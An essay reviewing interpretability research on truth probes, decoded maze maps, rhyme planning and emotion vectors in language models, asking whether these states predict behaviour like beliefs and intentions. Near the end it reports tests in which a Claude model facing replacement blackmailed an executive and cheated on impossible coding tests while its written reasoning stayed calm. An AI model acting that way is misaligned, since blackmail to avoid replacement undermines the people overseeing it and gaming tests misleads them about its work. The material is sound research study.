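Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions changes across a model's layers. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two were about equal, and in later layers t_G explained more. Since a direction's share of the variance grows with the square of its length, the formula above implies that an affirmative-only probe should fail in early layers and recover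 later. Such a probe did rank negated sentences about cities almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, and correctly by the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction pattern belongs to a transitional stage of processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions.

### Evidence that the direction works like a belief

A probe might classify simple facts accurately without detecting belief. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested probes against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained probes on whole activations and on single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. Accuracy was high in large models, and steering along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on varied data gave directions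 that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take them to support the view that models can have propositional attitudes, at least on philosophical accounts that define a belief by the role it plays.

The coherence is only moderate, which matters a good deal to a forecaster. If a probe gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.4, she can't tell which number to reason from. The steering result is also limited as a causal test.

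Believers make mistakes, so a state that was always right would be a poor candidate for a belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied whether models retract their answers. Readings of the models' internal states labeled the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even when those labels were factually wrong. Steering toward "correct" suppressed retractions, while steering toward "incorrect" strongly encouraged them. Steering toward "incorrect" first made the model more likely to continue past its answer and produce information it could check the answer against, such as a person's birthplace. It then increased the model's attention to the answer it had given.

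There is also evidence that training can move claims along the truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to the model Qwen3-32B with the method of Bürger and colleagues, using only sentences about cities and Spanish words. It then applied that direction unchanged to copies of the model, each trained on documents that described one of four versions of the world. Negating a claim lowered its score when the claim came from the world a copy was trained on, and raised it when the claim came from one of the other three. This held in all 12 cases that could be tested. Familiarity with certain words would not explain the result, because a claim and its negation share nearly all their words, so training should have raised the scores of both.

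A high AUROC doesn't make a probe reliable about a single statement. In the same study, the fixed direction reached a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models on 200 ordinary statements. But with the threshold set so that only 1 per cent of false statements were classified as true, the typical probe identified only half of the true ones.

Bürger and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B in 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. A classifier based on t_G, trained only on simple facts, separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. This suggests that t_G doesn't simply track what the model is about to say, since the classifier still marked the agent's denial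 of any bug problem as false.

### When the model has to count

Sentences about where cities are require the model to recall facts it learned in training. A person also has beliefs about things she has just worked out, and Poulis and colleagues tested whether truth directions extend to these. They used four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights, and made the sentences harder step by step:

- "The city of Paris is in France" needs one fact.
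- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" needs two facts, though the model can get by without counting if it compares the cities directly.
- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" needs five facts and a count.

A probe trained on the two-city sentences reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, little better than guessing. A probe trained on the five-city sentences reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained a fair amount of information about whether the count was right, but along a different direction from the one that worked for two cities. Even probes trained and tested on the same kind of list began to do worse once the lists had three cities.

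At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities well, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but it did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on two-step sums stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three-step sums.

This is clear evidence against uniformity, but weaker evidence against the idea that models have beliefs, because a model may not have finished counting by the time it reaches the last token. A person who hears the sentence about the five cities has no opinion about it either until she has counted. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. If a model answered the five-city questions correctly at the same point where the probe for simple facts performed at chance, the probe would be failing to detect something the model had worked out. If the model's answers were also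 at chance, there would be no belief for the probe to find. Sentences with longer lists are also longer, which may account for some of the difference.

Wording can change the direction a truth probe finds, even for simple facts. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction found without the question.

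### How a conversation can reverse the reading

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3, mainly the version with 27 billion weights. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and a second version of each with the opposite correct answer, so that a probe couldn't succeed by preferring "yes". They gave the model each question with each possible answer, recorded the activation at the answer, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

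Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was opposite day and to answer every question with the reverse of the truth. After a couple of examples, the probe's readings also reversed. The probe may have been measuring all along which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which answer was factual, because developers reward models for factual answers during training. The researchers therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data for all their later probes, so that these probes had to recognise the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

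The improved probe still reversed in ordinary-looking conversations. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the probe marked the factual answers to questions about those topics as non-factual and the non-factual answers as factual, while its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on the questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, and on the questions about consciousness from 86 to 36 per cent, but it still got 95 per cent of the general questions right. (People disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness, so the chakra results are easier to interpret.)

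Several variations help to explain the reversal:

- Gemma hadn't written either conversation. The researchers replayed scripts as though it had, and got similar results when they let it write its own side of the one about consciousness.
- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- After the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model was told it was under evaluation and criticised its earlier replies. The readings moved much of the way back, though not completely.
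- Reading a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the readings very little. A story about a conscious language model changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight version, so it may grow with model size.

Steering could go wrong in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that, with no earlier conversation, made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, steering along that direction made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, the same method had its usual effect. Anyone who wants to control a model with such a direction has to check its effect in the conversation where they plan to use it.

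### Whether the model was persuaded

A reversed reading could mean that the conversation changed what the model believes. The readings and the answers changed together, and only on the topics under discussion, as we would expect a person's beliefs to change after a persuasive conversation. But people who have been persuaded don't change their minds every time somebody else speaks, so it is hard to explain the argument between the two copies, or the partial recovery after a single exchange, as a change in belief.

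Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit role-play better, meaning that the model keeps its knowledge of the facts while the readings reflect the position of the character it is playing. Models can keep the facts separate from a character's beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and the models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. They found that one part of the activations holds a value, such as a colour, and a separate part selects whether to read out Anna's version or the real one. When they moved the contents of the first part from a question about Anna's belief to one about reality, or the other way round, the readout moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the transplanted value. The first part apparently did not record whether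 the colour was the one Anna believed or the real one. If truth directions work in a similar way, a probe could pick up a character's opinion and the researcher would mistake it for the model's.

However, role-play doesn't always change a truth probe's scores much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They scored false claims that each character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. A detailed prompt made the model identify itself as the character every time, but neither prompting nor training on 300 answers in character changed the scores much.

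The researchers compared this with two kinds of deeper training. *Open Character Training* trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and on the character's descriptions of itself. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on something narrow and harmful, here bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers also had each model assert a false claim, then either challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

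| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison isn't exact, because the shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the first two rows concern claims from the characters' own times. Still, the model in the first row says what Darwin would say and usually gives it up when challenged, often while staying in character. Someone who predicted from its statements that it would stand by them would be wrong six times out of seven. The other rows show that a smaller shift in the probe can also accompany a firmer defence of the claims. Open Character Training produced less than half the shift that emergent misalignment did, but made the model defend its claims slightly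 more often.

The readings reversed in the chakra conversation but hardly moved for Darwin. This could be because the two groups used different models and trained their probes differently, but the content of the conversations may matter more. In the chakra script, the model had already made many claims about chakras by the time the researchers asked about them, whereas the model playing Darwin hadn't been discussing the aether. If that difference explains the results, playing a role isn't enough to reverse a reading, and the model must also have discussed the topic in that role.

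### Whether the probe ever measured truth

The remaining possibility is that the probe measures something that usually goes along with truth. Training it on opposite-day examples excluded one candidate, a simple signal for which answer the model should give. Lampinen and colleagues cite an argument by Ravfogel and colleagues that suggests another: truth directions could arise just because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that had learned this pattern would benefit from a direction that tracks what sort of text it is reading. After several pages of false claims about chakras, another would be likely to come next, and the probe's reading would reverse without the model having come to believe any of them.

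The figures from Sturgeon and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training in character raised the score of false claims that a character would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43, which is nearly halfway to true. The probe must therefore have scored these claims well above ordinary falsehoods before the training. The claims are plausible, and many educated people once wrote them down as fact, so the probe may have been responding to how plausible or common they are. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

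They also found that the probe's scores correlated modestly (0.21) with whether a model playing a character defended a claim. The model defended about 7 per cent of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27 per cent of those scoring one standard deviation above. A measure of how plausible each claim sounds might have predicted the defences just as well.

### How to tell the explanations apart

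Suppose a chatbot has spent a long conversation playing a healer who recommends magnetic bracelets for arthritis, and a truth probe now classifies "Magnetic bracelets cure arthritis" as true. A researcher could leave the healer's words unchanged, end the role-play, and ask the chatbot to plan an arthritis clinic's budget. Alternatively, she could replay the same conversation after adding an opening instruction that the healer is a fraud who knows the bracelets are useless.

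| Change | The model was persuaded | The model is playing a believer | The probe tracks what fits the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role ends and the model plans a budget | Reading stays "true", and it buys bracelets | Reading returns to "false", and it buys none | The reading doesn't predict what it buys |
| The healer is a fraud | Reading probably "false", since nobody sincere has vouched for the bracelets | Reading "false" | Reading still "true", since the words are the same |

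The researcher can use the budget to tell persuasion from role-play, and the fraudulent healer to tell both from a probe that responds to the surrounding text. If the model did buy bracelets, the researcher could steer its internal state so that the probe's reading moved back toward "false" while the model planned the budget. If the model then bought fewer bracelets but still paid for the clinic's other treatments, the state that the probe reads would have some of the effects of a belief.

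She would have to decide whether to retrain the probe after the conversation. A retrained probe might find a new direction that separates the answers for some other reason. That is a good argument for the method in *Not One Belief* (2026), which fits a probe at the first turn of a conversation and then keeps it fixed. But a fixed probe can give wrong readings if the truth direction has moved. Emergent misalignment rotated that direction a long way, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, where 1 would mean no change. Sturgeon and colleagues scored those models with both the original probe and a retrained one. The original showed an equal or larger shift, so the rotation doesn't explain their result.

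Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. The case of the two copies arguing about consciousness resembles the first change. The probe's readings changed as soon as a different character spoke, which counts against persuasion as the explanation. The case of the estate agent and the termites resembles the second change, because the probe still read a lie as false when it suited the role and the conversation. This suggests that the probe reads what a character takes to be true, but only weakly, because a different, smaller model played the agent and the researchers read the probe after a single reply instead of a long conversation.

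## Whether decoded beliefs and plans predict what a model does

If Alice wrongly believes that the bakery is open, her belief is a better predictor of where she will drive than the bakery's real hours. Likewise, if researchers can decode a language model's beliefs from its activations, then given the model's goal, those beliefs should predict its actions better than the facts do when the two differ. Tests of truth probes don't settle whether this happens, because they mostly compare a probe's readings with the model's statements. A better test needs a task in which the model acts and we can calculate which actions would serve its goal.

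### A model that walks through a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, guided an agent through mazes. Each maze was a square grid printed as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid and chose to move up, down, left or right. The prompt told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so a move was optimal if it lay on a shortest route.

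About 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, falling from 97 per cent on 7 × 7 grids to 79 per cent on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model responded to the layout of the maze and didn't simply favour one direction.

The agent was easier to distract with a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71 against 76 per cent).

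Nobody would have predicted this from the goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys work. Adding a desire for keys to our description of the model might help us predict its behavior in the next maze with a key, but we would have learned about that desire from the model's mistakes.

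### Reading the agent's map

A model in a maze can make a wrong move because it is pursuing a different goal, or because it is pursuing the right goal with a mistaken idea of the maze. Purely behavioural measures of goal-directedness don't separate these cases, so Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the model's own map of the maze.

Researchers recorded the model's activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before it started to reason. They trained a probe to take one of these activations and the coordinates of a cell, and classify the cell as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every cell produced a complete map. A probe built from a small neural network labelled around 70 per cent of cells correctly. On 11 × 11 grids it labelled nearly 76 per cent correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe.

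In its maps, the probe often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, and it placed walls poorly. But even on the largest grids, the cell it marked as most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one.

The researchers then took the most likely cells for the agent and the goal, worked out the shortest routes between them on the decoded map, and compared the model's moves with those routes. On average, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

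### An error of one cell

A move can be wrong in the real maze but right on the decoded map, as in this small example with no walls. A is the agent, G is the real goal, and g is the goal's position on the decoded map.

```
.  G  g  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  A  .  .  .
```

The real goal is three steps away, and only moving up brings the agent closer. On the decoded map, the goal is four steps away, three up and one to the right, so moving up and moving right are equally good. If the agent moves right, it ends up four steps from the real goal, so the move is a mistake. But the move is optimal on the decoded map because it leaves the agent three steps from the decoded goal.

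If the two letters are swapped, the real goal is at g and the decoded one is at G. Moving right is then fine in the real maze but a mistake on the decoded map. If the model represented the goal's real location all along, the probe decoded it incorrectly.

### Why the real maze was a better guide

Overall, the decoded map of the model's beliefs predicted its moves less well than the real maze did, at 82.5 per cent against about 87 per cent. Arghal and colleagues also report that, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87 per cent were right in the real maze on the smallest grids and 61 per cent on the largest.

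| The move was optimal | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| In the real maze and on the decoded map | 887 | 656 |
| Only in the real maze | 86 | 131 |
| Only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| On neither | 14 | 85 |

When the real maze and the maze decoded by the probe predicted different moves on a small grid, the real maze was nearly always the better guide to what the model did. On the largest grids, they were about equally good. This is probably because the model represents small mazes correctly, so the real maze matches its beliefs more closely than a noisy probe's output does. The model makes more mistakes about larger mazes, and the probe detects enough of them to make up for its noise.

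Arghal and colleagues blame this result on choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal, which discards the decoded map's uncertainty about their positions. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions instead, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the real maze. But a map with more possible goals generally makes more moves count as optimal, so some of this improvement would have happened anyway.

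The small maze shows the same problem. If the agent moves up half the time and right half the time, every move is optimal on the decoded map and only half are optimal in the real maze. Yet a forecaster who had to name one move from the decoded map would also be right only half the time. A fairer comparison would turn each map into probabilities. Suppose every move that a map counts as wrong gets a probability of 0.05. The real maze then gives "up" 0.85, and the decoded map gives "up" and "right" 0.45 each. The average log scores are

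real maze: 0.5 ln 0.85 + 0.5 ln 0.05 ≈ −1.58

decoded map: ln 0.45 ≈ −0.80

The decoded map predicts the agent's moves better because its score is closer to zero. If the agent had always moved up, the real maze would have predicted them better, scoring ln 0.85 ≈ −0.16 against the decoded map's unchanged −0.80.

The 57.9 per cent also needs a baseline. In an open maze two of the four moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves will be optimal on the decoded map by chance. Researchers could check this by placing the goal as far from its real position as the decoded goal is, but in a random direction, and counting how many wrong moves are still optimal on the altered map.

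Beliefs were unlikely to give the best predictions in this experiment, because a model that sees the whole maze has few reasons to be wrong about it. Hiding part of the maze would create more false beliefs, but when Arghal and colleagues tried this, the model kept retracing its steps and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, did the same.

### Whether the model uses its map

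Research on decoded maps of this kind began with Othello-GPT. When researchers edited its decoded board, the model changed its moves to match. Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to look for similar evidence that GPT-OSS-20B relies on its map. They made pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the best move, and kept the pairs that the model handled correctly. Then they copied activations from one maze into the other.

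Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the maze tokens or the token just before the answer. In control pairs where both mazes required the same move, the move stayed the same all 144 times, so patching didn't simply disrupt the model.

This is weak evidence that the decoded map guides the model. Patching worked at two places, and the probe had not decoded the map from either. Also, replacing the activations for the maze's tokens in every layer is much like showing the model a different maze, and we would expect that to change its move whether or not it had built a map.

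The probe may also have used the wrong terms for the maze. Friedman and Duede point out that results on Othello-GPT depend heavily on whether researchers label the squares as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's. Li and colleagues had used a more complicated probe to read the board, but Nanda and colleagues found that a linear one could do it. Similarly, the maze model might track how far the goal is above or to the right of the agent, rather than the goal's row and column.

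Arghal and colleagues also trained decoders to predict the next ten moves from the activations. Their best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent from those recorded afterwards. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3 per cent, from activations recorded before the reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards. The model seems to go from a rough picture of the maze to a decision about the next step. By then its written reasoning has usually settled the move, so a forecaster could probably read the reasoning instead of decoding the activations.

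### Planning a rhyme

The causal evidence is better for plans in verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, while it wrote rhyming couplets. Haiku planned rhymes before starting a line, although a model that chooses one word at a time could write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. In one couplet, described in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active, including "rabbit", the word it was planning to use.

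The researchers then suppressed the features for the planned word and activated features for another, which changed how the line ended. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect, so the features at the line break were affecting a word several tokens later.

If we assume Haiku wants to write a rhyme, we can predict that the second line will end in a word that sounds like "grab it". We can also predict which word is likely by looking at the active features before Haiku writes the line. In this case, the decoded plan is consistent with the prediction from the goal and makes it more specific.

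Models also show signs of planning outside of rhyming. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, they often write out reasoning that justifies it. *What's the plan? (2026)* argues from this finding that a model must already be considering the answer before it writes the justification. This is plausible, though the hint could instead bias each step of the reasoning a little.

Attempts to find Haiku's kind of planning in other models have had mixed results. *What's the Plan?* reports that steering could change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. A linear probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they used activation patching, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

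These results are compatible, since steering can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't normally rely on the information at the line break. A probe can decode the rhyme there just because the first line determines the rhyme sound. A model might carry that information forward without using it, then attend to the first line when it needs a rhyming word.

A forecaster could still use the probe to predict the rhyme if the model doesn't rely on the information the probe decodes, as long as the probe's output and the rhyme remain correlated. But she couldn't change the rhyme by editing that information in the activations at the line break.

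### Whether a planned word is an intention

If a feature for "rabbit" is active before Haiku writes the line and helps to determine how the line ends, we might say that the model intends to write "rabbit". In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams explains five properties that philosophers associate with human intentions and compares two kinds of internal state with them. One is the *output feature*, which directly affects the probability of a particular token. Haiku's feature for a rhyming word is an example.

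The other is the *function vector*, which can make a model do a particular task, such as giving opposites. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will probably continue with "down". To find the vector for this task, researchers identify the attention heads that matter most for it, average each head's output over many examples, and add the averages.

Friedman and Duede summarise how Williams judged the two candidates:

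| Property | What it means for a person | Whether the model's states have it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge works to change what is in the fridge, while a belief about the beer has to match what is there | Plausibly yes |
| Distance in time | We can intend to do something now or to retire decades from now | To some extent, with effects at least ten tokens later |
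| Abstraction | We can intend to get a well-paid job without having decided which | Yes |
| Commitment | An intention settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Doubtful, since options the model doesn't choose still influence what it writes |
| Planning | An intention leads us to look for means and rules out conflicting intentions | Partly, since these states constrain one another without fully excluding conflicts |

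Williams concluded that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. He doubts that they involve commitment because a second possible rhyme still affects the line after the model has settled on the first.

Friedman and Duede reply that people, too, often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. For example, someone who intends to spend a week in Lisbon may pay extra for a changeable ticket because she would go to Porto if her friends cancelled. The possibility of going to Porto affects which ticket she buys, but she still intends to go to Lisbon. A second rhyme might play the same role for a model.

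The reply shows that a second rhyme's influence is compatible with commitment, but not that the model is committed. A researcher could test this by changing the first few words of the line so that "rabbit" still fits just as well. A committed model should keep "rabbit", even if "habit" would also work. She could then rule out "rabbit" halfway through the line, for instance by forbidding any mention of animals, and see whether the words already written leave room for "habit". If small, irrelevant changes switched the ending, the two words would be competing, and a forecast based on the stronger word would be much less reliable than a forecast based on an intention.

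### Predicting the effects of examples and steering together

Other researchers have decoded a state and tested what it predicts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) instead started from a theory of how beliefs change and used it to predict how a model would respond to two quite different interventions, in-context examples and activation steering.

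Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" with statements that suit a particular character, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The model rarely gives that character's answer by default. Researchers can make that answer more likely by putting up to 128 examples of the character's answers in the prompt or by steering the model's activations toward the character.

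On their account, both work by changing how strongly the model believes that it should answer as the character. Bayes' rule says that the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its earlier odds multiplied by how much better it explains the evidence than its rival does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Steering changes the earlier odds, and each example in the prompt counts as evidence:

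log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with neither. The number a sets how much steering matters and γ how much the examples matter. If examples were independent pieces of evidence, N alone would do. Earlier work had found that each extra example has less effect than the one before, and α allows for this. The probability of the character's answer is then

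P = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With 16 examples and no steering, the log odds are −6 + 4 = −2, so the model gives the character's answer 12 per cent of the time. The results for the other combinations are calculated the same way.

| Examples | Steering away (m = −1) | No steering | Steering toward (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
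| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The character's answer becomes the likelier one once the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples needed:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, this number is 64, 36 or 16, depending on the steering. A developer could use such a calculation to estimate how many examples a user would need to turn a model into a harmful character, and how many more they would need if the model were steered away from that character.

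Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α for each of five characters using some of the steering strengths, then predicted the results for the rest. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and actual values of N* at 0.97. The formula also worked on a different task, in which examples taught the model to use the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with their meanings switched. The formula would have failed if the two interventions had combined in a more complicated way, for instance if steering had mattered only when the prompt had few examples.

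This is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, since four numbers summarise the results for many combinations of examples and steering. It is less clear that the pattern involves beliefs, because the researchers didn't measure the model's belief in the character separately from its answers. They assumed that the strength of the belief equals the probability of the character's answer, so the experiment can't show that the belief predicts the answer. Someone who had never heard of Bayes' rule could fit the same curve and make the same forecasts, but the theory gives a reason to expect the effects of examples and steering to add together.

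The forecasts were also only for new steering strengths with the same characters, not for new kinds of situation, and they fit averages better than single answers. Steering followed the formula only within a limited range of strengths, and it had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues also made steering vectors from prompts with several examples of a character's answers. These vectors were weaker than vectors of the same length made from single questions, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

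## What internal features for emotions, traits and thoughts show

We explain people's behaviour by their emotions, traits and thoughts as well as their beliefs and plans. We say that someone acted out of desperation, is a flatterer, or had something on her mind. Researchers have found directions in activation space that match words like these, and steering along them often changes a model's behaviour in the way the word suggests. This doesn't by itself show that a model with a steerable "desperate" direction can be desperate.

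### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and built a vector for each:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels it.
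2. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They found the directions in which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text, and removed those directions from the vectors.

Vectors made from stories might respond only to emotional language, so the researchers tested them on messages that describe a situation without naming the emotion, such as one about an eviction notice that was meant to activate "desperate". In a harder test, a user says she feels great because Tylenol has taken away all her pain, and asks for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The messages differ by only one digit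 and the user is cheerful in both, so the vector seems to track how dangerous the situation is.

The vectors also affected which activities the model said it preferred. The researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that is d points ahead is

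P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so "blissful" would turn an even choice into one that the model makes 77 per cent of the time, and "hostile" would reduce it to 15 per cent.

The researchers steered the model with 35 emotion vectors, all at the same strength. Each vector's effect on the model's preferences closely matched how well its activation had correlated with those preferences before steering (r = 0.85). This helps rule out a general disturbance, whose effect wouldn't depend on the emotion. But the researchers added the vectors to the words that described each activity, so the model may have chosen an activity because it read the activity as blissful, without being in a blissful state itself.

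### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of this research, describes two tests of more worrying behaviour. In the first, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Steering the model toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering it toward "calm" lowered it.

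In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report a rate of 72 per cent when the researchers steered toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and zero when they did the opposite. Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

In the second test, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once a cheat had passed the tests. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone judging its mood from the text would have had no warning.

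Other emotions gave less consistent results. A moderate push toward "anger" increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Both results make sense for a person, who might ruin a plan out of rage or be too nervous to attempt one. But a forecaster who had predicted that blackmail would rise with anger would have been wrong at high strengths.

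### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to express itself and behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. They don't claim that it feels anything, and they say the mechanism may be quite unlike the brain's. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activations. The vectors mostly encode whichever emotion matters for the current or next phrase, whoever has it. For example, the "desperate" vector was also active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet.

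The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think this falls short of emotion even in a functional sense. They argue that emotions have two functions. The first is to interpret situations, and they accept that the vectors partly support this. But they point out that in people the same emotion produces different brain activity at different times, so one consistent vector for fear looks to them more like knowledge of the concept. This argument is weak, because averaging 1,200 stories yields a single vector however much the activations vary from story to story.

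The second function is to reorganise how we think and act. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares us to flee, for as long as the episode lasts. Goldenberg and Gross say that the vectors do nothing like this, and that each run through the network has a fixed structure. But which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on depends on the activations, so the vectors might still redirect attention. A researcher could steer toward "afraid", measure whether the heads attend more to the threatening parts of a prompt, and see how long the change lasts after the steering stops. Goldenberg and Gross say that such sustained changes would persuade them.

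### From a steering effect to a state of mind

The steering results are what we would expect if the model represents desperation and writes the assistant as a desperate character, so they don't show that the model is desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves compare the model to an author and the assistant to its character. If we kept reminding a novelist of desperation while she wrote, her characters would probably take more desperate measures, even if she was comfortable.

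The name of the vector also goes beyond the evidence. The researchers chose the word "desperate" before they had the vector, and the vector also promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". It might track being in a hurry, or having run out of options. To test this, one could give the model two coding tasks, one with a close deadline and an easy honest solution, the other with no deadline and no honest solution. If the vector is more active in the first task, "hurried" is the better label, and we should expect cheating to depend on deadlines.

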